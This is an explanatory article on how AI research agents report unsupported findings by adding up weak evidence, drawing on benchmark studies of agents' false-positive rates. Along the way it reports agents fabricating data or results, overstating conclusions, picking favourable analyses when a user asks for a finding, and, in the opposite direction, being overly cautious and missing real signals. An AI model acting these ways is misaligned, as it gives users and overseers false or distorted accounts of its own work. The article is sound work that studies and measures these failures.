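# How AI research agents reach false positives by adding up weak evidence

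## What the error is, and the statistics needed to see it

A research agent is a large language model that plans analyses, runs code or experiments, reads the results and states a conclusion. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines such agents as systems that choose the next action without a human in at least one stage of the research. An agent that picks its own tests must also judge what the results show together. This final judgement, the agent's verdict, can be wrong even when the agent ran every test correctly. For example, an agent may find several weak results for a hypothesis, none of them convincing, and report the hypothesis as supported because there are several.

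Suppose a user asks an agent whether a dietary supplement lowers blood pressure. The agent finds five datasets that record both supplement use and blood pressure, and runs one test in each.

| Dataset | One-sided p-value | The agent's comment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | "approaching significance" |
| B | 0.10 | "same direction" |
| C | 0.15 | "consistent trend" |
| D | 0.30 | "weak but positive" |
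| E | 0.85 | "dose probably too low" |

The agent concludes that the hypothesis is "supported by converging evidence". It never looked up the doses in dataset E or checked whether any of the datasets share patients.

Real agents write reports much like this one. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding agent since superseded, datasets in which they had shuffled every column separately, which destroys any real relationship between the columns. One question was whether modern humans lose more teeth than three groups of other primates. The agent compared humans with each group and got p-values of 0.078, 0.684 and 0.145. The lowest came from the comparison with chimpanzees, which had lost more teeth than humans in that data. The agent had been instructed to answer "No" if the results were not consistently significant,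 but it wrote that humans "tend to have higher" rates of tooth loss and put its answer at 60 on a scale where 100 is a strong yes.

### What a p-value measures

The null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect, here that the supplement does not lower blood pressure. A p-value measures how badly the data fit that claim. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed. For dataset A, this means that if the supplement did nothing and every other assumption of the test held, about 8 studies in 100 would show a difference at least this favourable.

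"One-sided" means that only differences in the predicted direction count as extreme, so a one-sided p-value above 0.5 means the difference was in the opposite direction. In dataset E, the people who took the supplement had higher blood pressure, and a test of the opposite claim, that the supplement raises blood pressure, would have given a p-value of 0.15. Dataset E is therefore as much evidence against the hypothesis as dataset C is for it.

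The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the probability of that assumption. A p-value of 0.08 therefore does not mean there is an 8% probability that chance produced the result, let alone a 92% chance that the supplement works. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) uses 0.08 as an example in its list of 25 misinterpretations. The calculation also assumes that nobody selected the result for its size. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training, so a human who checks an agent's report may well make the same mistake as the agent.

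Researchers usually turn the p-value into a decision by comparing it with a significance threshold fixed in advance, most often 0.05. The threshold sets the false-positive rate. When no effect exists and the other assumptions hold, a test with a 0.05 threshold reports an effect 5% of the time. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Studies often aim for 80% power and fall short. Greenland and colleagues point out that even at 80% power, two studies of a real effect will both reach significance only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and only one will in another 32% of cases. The excuse for dataset E sounds reasonable because some misses are normal for a true hypothesis.

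An agent's verdict also has a false-positive rate and a power, but nobody chose them, so they have to be measured. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) treats the verdict as a test and finds false-positive rates of 16–44% in four agents that set their own standard of evidence.

### Likelihood ratios and odds

A p-value describes only a world without the effect. Weighing evidence for a hypothesis also requires knowing how probable the result would have been with the effect present. The likelihood ratio compares the two: it is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 is no evidence at all, and a ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, a paper on how generative AI produces false findings, build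 their argument on the rule that connects this ratio to belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the hypothesis before the result came in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If one supplement of this kind works for every four that do not, the prior odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A result with a likelihood ratio of 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The result supports the hypothesis, but the hypothesis is still more likely false than true.

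Ratios from independent results multiply. Five results with a ratio of 1.5 each give 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which would turn odds of 1 to 4 into almost 2 to 1. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, cites a convention that treats a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong, so five weak results can together come close to moderately strong evidence. But if all five restate the same observation, the combined ratio is still 1.5.

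### Why "not significant" is neither absence nor mild support

A p-value above the threshold is compatible both with no effect and with an effect the study was too small to detect. Halsey reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly present a non-significant result as showing no effect.

The agent in the example makes the opposite mistake and reads "not significant" as "slightly significant". Suppose we know only that a test missed the 0.05 threshold. With 80% power, a miss has a probability of 0.20 if the effect exists and 0.95 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so the miss cuts the odds on the hypothesis to about a fifth of their previous value. With 10% power, the ratio is 0.90/0.95, and the miss barely changes the odds. A miss alone can never raise the odds as long as the test is more likely to reach significance with the effect than without it.

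The exact p-value carries more information than the fact that a result missed the significance threshold, and 0.08 from a modest study may well favor the hypothesis slightly. Wasserstein and Lazar call even a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, weak evidence against the null hypothesis. Larger p-values can favor the null hypothesis. The agent called a one-sided p-value of exactly 0.30 "weak but positive", but in a standard test with 80% power, that result is about six times as probable without the effect as with it.

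### When weak results do add up

It can still be valid to combine weak evidence. Greenland and colleagues describe five studies of the same hypothesis, each with a p-value of 0.10. None is significant on its own, but Fisher's formula, a standard way of combining p-values, gives a combined p-value of 0.01. A reader who counted zero significant results out of five and concluded that there was no effect would have ignored good evidence.

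Medicine depends on this kind of addition. The logo of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, shows one such analysis, of corticosteroids for women at risk of giving birth too early. Each horizontal line is one trial, and the diamond is the combined result, which shows a clear benefit. *Evidence of surgical outcomes fluctuates over time* recounts how Lau and colleagues showed in 1992 that pooled trials of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, had already established its benefit before researchers ran two more very large trials. Those later trials may have been unnecessary. *Accumulating Research*, which gathers many analyses of this type, concludes that earlier pooling might have reduced illness and deaths, including among trial participants who continued to receive a placebo.

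*Evidence of surgical outcomes fluctuates over time* reports that significant pooled findings have later disappeared, especially once large, well-designed trials became available. So even careful pooling by people who know the trials can be wrong, and an agent that pools by impression has a much weaker basis for its conclusions.

### Four conditions for adding weak evidence

Adding up weak evidence is sound when each test bears on the hypothesis, the tests are independent, and the researcher includes failed tests in the total and discloses every analysis. The supplement report doesn't show that any of the last three conditions was met.

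A test bears on a hypothesis if its result would be more or less likely if the hypothesis were true. If dataset D had recorded sleep quality instead of blood pressure, its result might have been much the same whether or not the supplement lowers blood pressure. Its likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and multiplying any number of such ratios gives about 1.

Tests are not independent when they share data or errors. If datasets A and B enrolled the same patients, the same chance variation can produce both favourable results, so the second adds very little evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa note that, in general, the evidence from correlated hits levels off as their number grows. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on brain-imaging research, reports this error in a current model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In all three of its runs, the model called it supported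 that people whose tau (a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease) builds up faster also decline faster. In one run, its own uncertainty interval, computed by redrawing the participants at random, included zero. The model gave more weight to the 94% of its analysis variants that were significant, but those variants all reused the same participants. The expert answer was "undetermined", because only 68% of 2,000 random redraws of the participants supported the claim.

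Failed tests must be counted, so dataset E belongs in the total with the others. Low doses may explain its result, but the agent thought of that explanation after seeing the p-value and did not question the favourable datasets in the same way. Leaving out E also changes the conclusion, because Fisher's formula gives a combined p-value just under 0.05 for the four favourable results but above 0.05 for all five. Agents seem prone to this kind of error. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

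Disclosure matters because five reported results are weaker evidence if the agent ran forty tests than if it ran five. Wasserstein and Lazar want researchers to report how many hypotheses they explored, every decision about data collection, every analysis and every p-value. That record is often missing for agents. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that a reader needs to reproduce a run.

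### How the error differs from fabrication, bugs and p-hacking

Agents also fail in cruder ways. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models tasks in which the source file contained no data. All seven made up data, differing only in whether they disclosed it. In *FARS* (2026), reviewers compared papers that a system had written without human help with the underlying code and logs, and 21 of 282 reviews described fabricated results. Coding and execution faults are common too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an evaluation by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve experiments failed to run and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers.

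Someone who opens the data file or reruns the code has a good chance of finding faults like these. The same check finds nothing wrong with the supplement report, because its five p-values are correct. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, two agents judged 36 published claims three times each. In all 18 runs, the agents' code regenerated every number they had reported, but the agents disagreed with the experts on 26.9% of the verdicts.

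Deliberate p-hacking is closer to this error. A p-hacker runs many analyses, then reports those with small p-values and hides the rest to get a significant result. The agent in the example reports all five of its results, none of them significant, and misjudges their combined strength. An agent can do both. Unintentional selection distorts p-values as much as dishonest selection does.

### Three verdicts

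Zhong and colleagues required their agents to label each claim as supported, contradicted or undetermined, and their experts used "undetermined" where the evidence was insufficient. Without that third option, an agent with the five supplement results would have to conclude either that there is an effect or that there isn't, and the data don't justify either conclusion.

Failing to find an effect is not enough to call a claim "contradicted". An equivalence test can provide the evidence needed. Halsey explains it with imaginary data on the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting. The researcher decides beforehand that a difference under 10 beats a minute would not matter, then tests separately whether the data rule out a difference above +10 and one below −10. If the p-values are 0.003 and 0.01, the data rule out both, and the researcher can conclude that there is no meaningful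 difference. If the second p-value is 0.437 instead, the data are inconclusive because a meaningful difference remains possible.

The right verdict on the supplement is "undetermined". It may still work, in which case the agent's "supported" was correct by luck. If it does not, the agent's verdict is a false positive, because it called a false hypothesis "supported". The agents in NIBench also went wrong in deciding when to answer "undetermined". Neither model ever called a supported claim contradicted or a contradicted claim supported, and every disagreement with the experts was about whether the evidence justified a definite answer.

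## How often agents report support where there is none

Researchers need cases with a known answer to measure how often an agent reports support that isn't there. They can give the agent null data, which is simulated or shuffled so that the claimed effect is absent, and count how often it reports the effect anyway. They can also have experts decide what a real dataset supports and compare the agent's verdict with theirs.

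### Simulated returns with nothing to find

Liu gave four agents the same 700 simulated monthly returns on an asset, along with eight anonymous candidate predictors. Each agent had to build a forecasting model that it believed would beat a simple benchmark, the average of all past returns. It could conclude that its model would beat the benchmark (a positive conclusion), that it would not, or that there was no predictability to find. The agents could make up to 40 calls to run code and try specifications, and nobody told them how much evidence to require.

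Of the 350 samples in the main experiment, 240 contained one predictor with a weak linear relation to the next month's return, explaining 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of the variance. In the other 110, none of the eight candidates had any relation to later returns.

For comparison, Liu ran a conventional test on the same samples. It regresses returns on each of the eight predictors and on the average return of the past 12 months, then adjusts the nine p-values by Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The test finds predictability if any adjusted p-value is below 0.05.

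| | Positive in 110 null samples | 95% interval | Positive in 80 samples with a 1% signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 25–43% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 11–24% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 35–53% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 27–45% | 44% |
| Holm-corrected test | 8% | | 56% |

All four agents claimed to have found something in null data at least twice as often as the test gave a false positive. Liu had not set a significance level, so the agents broke no instruction, and their rates reflect the standard of evidence each one chose. Those standards differed a lot even between two models from the same developer, with Terra's rate almost three times Sol's. Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model, hardly distinguished signal from noise.

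### Why more detections did not mean better detection

Opus and Terra found more of the real signals than the regression test did. That alone is not a good reason to use them, because any procedure can find more real signals by accepting weaker evidence, and would find all of them by always answering "yes".

Liu therefore loosened the regression test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's, and compared detection rates again. Opus had a false-positive rate of 36% in the 80 null samples used here. When Liu matched the test to that rate using 8,000 newly simulated null samples, it detected about 84% of the 1% signals, 10 points more than Opus. When Liu instead used the samples the agents had analysed, the test detected about 68%, 6 points fewer than Opus. The 95% intervals for these differences (Opus minus the test) were −21 to 2 points and −6 to 14 points. Both include zero, as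 do the intervals for Sol and Terra under both methods. Qwen3-32B did clearly worse than the test, by 42 points under the first method and 26 under the second.

The two methods disagree because the agents got an unlucky set of null samples. In 51% of those 80 samples, the best candidate predictor was significant at the 5% level before correction, compared with 39% in the larger simulated population. The agents' false-positive rates on typical null data of this kind may therefore be somewhat lower than those in the table.

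The comparison doesn't rule out an advantage for the agents. With the test set on the agents' own samples, Terra's interval runs from a 2-point disadvantage to a 24-point advantage. The design also favours the test, which checks each candidate for a linear relation, the only kind present, so agents had no chance to show skill at finding more complicated patterns. Still, leniency alone could explain the higher detection rates of Opus and Terra, so those rates aren't evidence of skill.

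### The effect of stating a 5% rule

Liu then added one sentence to the three commercial agents' instructions, telling them to claim outperformance only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated". It did not specify a test or a way to adjust for the search.

With the rule, the false positive rate on null samples fell from 34% to 3% for Opus, from 41% to 1% for Terra, and from 20% to zero for Sol. Liu reran Sol and Terra without the rule for this comparison, in case OpenAI had changed the models behind those names, so their starting figures differ slightly from the table. Across the three agents, 100 verdicts on null samples switched from positive to something else, and none switched to positive.

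Detection of the 1% signal also fell, from 74% to 45% for Opus, from 59% to 6% for Sol and from 71% to 15% for Terra. A stricter threshold always loses some detections, and Liu's rough benchmarks show how much of the loss was avoidable. A regression test with Opus's false-positive rate under the rule would detect about 39% of the signals, so Opus lost no more than would be expected. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would detect about 25%, well above the rates for Sol and Terra. Those two agents became much more cautious than the rule required and missed signals that an ordinary test would have detected.

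An alternative is to let a fixed statistical test make the final decision instead of the agent. Liu applied such a test to the submitted forecasts over 360 later months that the agents had never seen. It gave positive conclusions in at most 5% of null samples and detected 25–28% of the 1% signals for the commercial agents. That is far better than Sol under the rule and far worse than Opus.

### The effect of a sentence about earlier research

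In a separate experiment, Liu gave each commercial agent the same 160 datasets with three versions of the instructions. One was the original, and the other two each added a sentence, saying either that earlier research pointed to a real signal or that success was very unlikely.

| Share of positive conclusions | Sceptical sentence | No sentence | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
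| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The optimistic sentence also made positive conclusions more common in the samples with no signal. Earlier research is evidence, and an analyst who trusts it should need less from the new data, but the agents had no studies to examine, only a user's assurance that they existed. If a user who already believes in the effect tells the agent so and then treats its conclusion as new support, the user has counted the same belief twice.

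The experiment is flawed because Liu built the datasets by drawing random shocks from a finite pool of real ones, so sequences of returns recurred and some of Terra's models exploited the repeats. When Liu recoded every such run in the way least favourable to the finding, Terra's gap between the optimistic and sceptical versions shrank from 53 points to 42.

Two runs of the same agent on the same sample also reached different verdicts 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. The agents' stated confidence did little to identify bad verdicts. When the commercial agents predicted that their models would beat the benchmark, they put the probability at 59–69% on average, but the models succeeded in only 35–48% of those cases. Using the stated probability along with the verdict barely improved predictions of which models would succeed. Rewolinski and colleagues found much the same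 when they asked a supervising agent to estimate how often a repeat of an analysis would come out more positive. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual frequency on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data.

### What a "supported" verdict is worth

A verdict has a likelihood ratio just as a test result does, and the two rates that Liu measured are enough to calculate it:

likelihood ratio of "supported" = detection rate / false-positive rate

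For Opus without the rule, this ratio is 74/34, or about 2.2. If one hypothesis in ten is true, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and a "supported" verdict raises them to 2.2 to 9, a probability of about 20%. With the rule, which is a one-sentence instruction, the ratio is 45/3, or 15, and the same verdict raises the odds to 15 to 9, a probability of about 63%.

A verdict other than support is also evidence about whether an effect is real. Its likelihood ratio is the share of real effects for which the agent doesn't report support, divided by the share of null cases for which it doesn't. The table applies both calculations to Liu's figures, starting from a 10% prior.

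| | Ratio of "supported" | Probability after "supported" | Probability after any other verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, no rule | 2.2 | 20% | 4% |
| Opus, 5% rule | 15 | 63% | 6% |
| Sol, no rule | 3.0 | 25% | 5% |
| Sol, 5% rule | no finite estimate | no finite estimate | 9% |
| Terra, no rule | 1.7 | 16% | 5% |
| Terra, 5% rule | 15 | 63% | 9% |
| Holm-corrected test | 7 | 44% | 5% |

Under the rule, Sol gives a negative answer in 94% of cases with a real signal, so a negative answer leaves the probability of a real signal close to its initial 10%. Opus would be a better choice than Sol for discarding bad ideas, with or without the rule.

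The ratios under the rule are much less certain than they look, because the false-positive rate in the denominator is so small that a few extra errors change the ratio a lot. Opus's 3% comes from 3 positive conclusions in 110 samples, and its 95% interval runs from 1% to 8%. At 8%, the ratio is 45/8, or about 5.6, and a 10% prior rises only to 38%. At 1%, the ratio is 45 and the prior rises to 83%. The 63% figure is therefore consistent with a hypothesis being anywhere from probably false to very probably true, even before allowing for uncertainty in the detection rate. The estimate without the rule is steadier, since a false-positive rate of 25–43% gives ratios between 1.7 and 3.0 and probabilities between 16% and 25%.

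Sol's measured rate of 0% has the same problem. Its interval reaches 3%, so the true ratio could be as low as 2, which is no better than Opus's ratio without any rule. More null samples would narrow these intervals. With 1,000 instead of 110, a measured rate of 3% would have an interval of about 2–4%, and Opus's ratio would be between 11 and 22.

These ratios apply to a signal that explains 1% of the variance. An agent detects weaker signals less often, so its "supported" is weaker evidence when the plausible effects are smaller. The ratios also can't be multiplied across repeated runs on one dataset, because the runs share any chance pattern in the data. If Opus reports "supported" three times on the same sample, the combined ratio is far below 2.2 × 2.2 × 2.2.

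### When the user asks for a finding

Liu's agents were explicitly allowed to answer "no predictability". In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) used a prompt that pushed harder for a positive finding. They simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome, and told the agent that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. The agent could choose among nine outcomes, each measured twice, and among subgroups and regression models.

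GPT-6-Luna, the agent they studied most closely, reported a p-value of 0.05 or less in 97 of 99 such datasets. In the same kind of test, Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%. Luna also reported a significant effect in 97.1% of 102 datasets based on real data, which the researchers made by taking three published studies and shuffling the treatment labels or adding an imaginary treatment.

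Luna's false positives came from choosing each analysis after seeing the data, not from errors in its code. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's programs on new datasets with no effect, the programs gave significant results only 4.1–5.9% of the time, as valid tests should.

The researchers also planted a real effect, a rise of 6.2 percentage points in employment, and Luna reported a significant result every time. A significant result from Luna therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 100/98, or 1.02, which leaves a 10% prior at about 10%. A user who sends this prompt and gets a significant p-value learns almost nothing about whether the programme works.

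Liu's experiment measured the agent's verdict and this one measured the p-value it reported, so the prompt alone does not explain the gap between 34% and 54% for Opus. Agents can also reach a false "yes" in two ways within a single task. Rewolinski and colleagues found both when they read the analyses in which GPT-5.2-Codex affirmed a relationship in shuffled data. In some, the agent misunderstood statistical significance. In others, it tried several tests and based its answer on the lowest p-value.

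### Agents against experts on real data

Real scientific data are messier than simulated data. For NIBench, Zhong and colleagues used real records from 5,029 participants in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each judged 36 claims related to three published papers. They judged every claim three times, for a total of 108 judgments per model. The agents had to choose the participants, measurements and statistical models themselves.

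Experts set the correct answers by reviewing a reference analysis for each claim. They considered the size and uncertainty of the effect, and how the result changed under other reasonable choices of participants, measurements and models.

Every run was reproducible and passed the checks for known data-processing errors, but each model agreed with the experts on only 79 of its 108 judgments (73.1%). The models tended to err in opposite directions.

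| | Agreed with experts | Too certain | Too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 7 | 22 |

"Too certain" means that the agent gave a definite answer where the experts said "undetermined", and "too cautious" means that it said "undetermined" where the experts gave a definite answer. Astra would suit someone worried about unsupported claims and Opus someone worried about missed findings, a difference that an accuracy score alone doesn't show.

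The clearest example of excessive certainty is Opus's verdict on the claim about tau and cognitive decline. Opus called the claim supported, although its estimate of the standardised coefficient in that run was +0.189 with an interval of −0.009 to +0.367, which includes zero. It remarked that the interval "grazes zero", blamed noisy measurements from a few participants who had only two scans, and relied on the 94% of its variants that were significant.

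The 94% comes from running many variants of the analysis, which shows whether the result depends on the analyst's choices. The interval comes from redrawing participants and shows whether the result depends on who happened to be in the sample. A result can hold under every change of model and still depend on a few unusual people. The experts' reference analysis had a median coefficient of about +0.10, with a resampling range of −0.05 to +0.26. That median is roughly a third to a half of Opus's estimates across its three runs.

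Astra made the opposite mistake on the claim that people with both amyloid and tau, the two proteins that mark Alzheimer's disease, progress to dementia faster than people with neither. Among participants with both, 6 of 36 progressed, compared with 2 of 342 with neither. All 16 versions of the reference analysis supported the claim, as did 98% of 300 random redraws. Astra itself estimated that the hazard, or rate of progression, was 45 times as high in the group with both proteins, with an interval from 8.9 to 229.5. Yet it answered "undetermined" in all three runs because there were so few cases. The small number of cases made the size of the difference uncertain, but the claim was only about its direction, which was in little doubt.

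Zhong and colleagues also asked both models to judge the claims without data. Opus's verdicts matched the experts' 59.3% of the time and Astra's 40.7%. Analysing the data therefore added about 14 points for Opus and 32 for Astra, and the models could have reached much of the 73.1% agreement from prior knowledge or the wording of the claims. On the claims about how tau accumulates over time, Opus matched the experts more often without the data (75.0%) than with it (66.7%). Without data, both models always answered "supported" on the claim about tau and cognitive decline. After the analysis, Astra changed its answer but Opus did not.

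### Where conclusions go wrong

In NIBench, the agents computed correctly but judged less well, and expert ratings of Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, show a similar gap. Kosmos works on one question for up to 12 hours, alternating between analyzing data and reading papers, then writes reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three of these reports and asked scientists to check each one by their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

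| Type of statement | Rated accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All 102 statements | 79.4% |

The interpretations matter most to a reader because they are where the results are put together and given a meaning, but they were also the smallest group. The percentages fit counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19, and with only 19 interpretations, the 95% interval for their rate is about 36–77%. The gap between them and the other two groups is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Mitchener and colleagues, who built Kosmos, attribute the low figure to its tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also noted that Kosmos makes excessively strong claims.

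One of the discoveries Mitchener and colleagues present shows how a weak result can become part of a stronger claim. Kosmos was looking for how a genetic variant protects against type 2 diabetes. It tested five nearby genes against several databases of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, and kept any match among 12 candidate factors. One factor, ATF3, reached p = 0.042 in one database, and another match for it had p = 0.31. The final report combined ATF3 binding with changes in chromatin and gene expression into "a plausible protective pathway". It described the expression changes as coherent in direction "though variably powered". Later checks by Mitchener and colleagues supported a link between diabetes and one of the genes, SSR1. But the checks they describe concern the gene, and a p-value of 0.042 picked from several databases and 12 factors is little evidence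 that ATF3 is involved.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions from published machine-learning papers, withheld the methods and findings, and checked whether the agents could rediscover the findings. A language model split each agent's conclusion into separate claims and compared them with the paper. Any claim that the paper's findings did not support counted as a false positive. Even for the most precise agent, almost half of all claims were false positives.

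| Share of false-positive claims | Contradicts the paper | Unrelated to the question | Too general | Plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with o4-mini | 42.0% | 47.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 66.7% | 28.3% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 70.9% | 14.0% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 10.9% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

The last column shows that agents seldom lost points for valid discoveries the original researchers had missed. Most of the false positives contradicted the published finding or did not address the question.

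"False positive" is broader here than in Liu's experiment because it includes wrong claims that an effect is absent. In one task, an agent tested whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for some racial groups. It got usable answers to only 182 of its 500 prompts, found no significant differences, and concluded that the model did not treat any group differently. The published study had found an association between demographic attributes and the model's recommendations. Claims in the table are also grouped by how they relate to the paper, not by how the agent reached them. A conclusion built from several weak results could fall into any of the four columns, so the table can't show how common that mistake is. Wang and colleagues ran most of these tests in August 2025, and the models are now several generations old.

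### What null data and expert answers can establish

Researchers who make null data know that any positive verdict on it is wrong, so nobody has to judge the verdicts case by case. Liu could therefore report a false-positive rate with an interval around it and, by planting signals in other samples, a detection rate. The likelihood ratio requires both rates, and on null data alone an agent that always answered "no" would look perfect.

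A false-positive rate measured this way applies only to the agent, prompt and kind of data tested. Sol's rate was 16% or 20% under Liu's neutral instructions and zero when one sentence was added to them, so a rate measured with one prompt is a poor guide to the rate with another.

Data meant to be null can also contain a real pattern. The recurring returns in Liu's experiment on earlier research were real even in the samples meant to have none, so an agent that used them was not simply wrong. Shuffling every column separately, as Rewolinski and colleagues did, removes the effect but also every other relationship, which leaves data unlike any the agent will meet in practice. Gunsilius and colleagues avoided this in two of their three real studies by shuffling only the treatment.

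Simulated and randomised nulls don't reproduce confounding. For example, people who take a supplement may also exercise more, which may lower their blood pressure even if the supplement does nothing. An agent analysing such data can find a strong association and report a false positive even if it interprets every p-value correctly. False-positive rates measured on these nulls therefore probably understate the errors agents make with observational data.

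Expert answers cover real data with all these complications, and they can show when an agent is too cautious as well as too certain. But they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, because the experts don't know which hypotheses are true either. When NIBench's experts marked a claim "undetermined", they meant that the evidence in one cohort didn't settle it. Opus's 18 over-certain judgments were mistakes about what that evidence could support, and some of the claims may still be true.

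## Judging what one test is worth

An agent can't combine its results properly if it has misjudged each one. Before combining a result with others, anyone checking a verdict should ask whether the p-value is valid, whether the hypothesis predicts the result, and how much more likely the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The agent in the supplement example asked none of these questions and just described each p-value with a phrase such as "approaching significance".

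### Whether the p-value is valid

A p-value is valid if, when there is no effect, it falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, below 0.01 at most 1% of the time, and so on. Validity depends on whether the test suits the data. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the tumour's purity. The agent noticed a few extreme samples in the dataset but fitted a linear regression anyway, and reported a highly significant association that came from those samples alone. A rank-based test, which uses only the order of the values, found no significant association.

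Miao and colleagues built P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine, to measure how common such errors are. In each task, the agent gets a question, a dataset and a description of the variables, and must choose the method itself. It writes and runs code, then reports a p-value and whether it rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. The correct answers come from rerunning the analyses behind published papers and biostatistics course notes, and experts checked every task. The 222 hard tasks need careful modelling, as in survival analysis, or contain planted problems such as outliers.

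| Share of attempts | Easy: right decision | Easy: right p-value too | Hard: right decision | Hard: right p-value too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

A coin toss would get half of the decisions right, so 58.3% on the hard tasks is poor. Scores can fall below half because unreadable answers count as wrong. The standard for a "right" p-value is also generous. If the correct value is 0.08, anything from 0.05 to about 0.21 passes. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.4 several times since its release in March 2026, and newer models may well do better.

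An answer marked wrong on P-Bench may still be a valid p-value, because each task has only one reference analysis and other analyses may be defensible. In one simulated task that Miao and colleagues used for training, the reference is a rank-based test with p = 0.018, while an ordinary t-test gives 0.07. With 200 skewed observations, the t-test's main fault is probably low power, which would not produce false positives.

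The last row of the table shows the effect of training. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Coder, a small open-weight model, on worked analyses of simulated data. They then applied reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward depending on how close the reported p-value was to the correct one. The resulting agent, Fisher-R1, beat GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks. Much of the improvement from training came from completing more analyses. In one run of the smaller 7B version over all 425 tasks, operational failures fell from 185 to 36. Among the tasks without such failures, the share where it chose the wrong method fell from about 21% to 7%.

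Even after training, Fisher-R1 solved only 23% of the tasks with planted data problems, up from 12%. Most of its remaining errors were in specifying the statistical model and handling bad data, and Miao and colleagues found none that was purely a miscalculated p-value. Someone checking an agent's p-value should therefore look at the outliers, missing data and choice of model before redoing the arithmetic.

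### Why a p-value is not a weight

A valid p-value of 0.02 can be much weaker evidence against the null hypothesis than odds of 50 to 1. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a trial of an HIV vaccine in Thailand. Of 8,197 people who received the vaccine, 51 became infected, compared with 74 of 8,198 who received a placebo, for a one-sided p-value of 0.02. The likelihood ratio against the null hypothesis depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis predicts. Averaged over the range of effects that the study team had considered plausible, the ratio was 4. Its highest possible value was 8.35, for a hypothesis that predicted exactly the effect the trial found.

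A p-value does not account for how probable the result would be if the effect were real, and it includes the probability of stronger results that did not occur. "p below 0.05" also covers stronger results, so it carries a different amount of evidence from "p = 0.049". In a standard one-sided test with 80% power, a result known only to be significant has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16. If the p-value is known to be just under 0.05, the ratio is only about 2.7. An agent that records "significant" but not the p-value can therefore overstate the evidence about sixfold.

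*Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) describes a long series of imaginary drug trials in which half of the drugs do almost nothing. Among the drugs with a p-value of 0.05, at least 23%, and typically close to 50%, are ineffective.

### The most that a p-value can be worth

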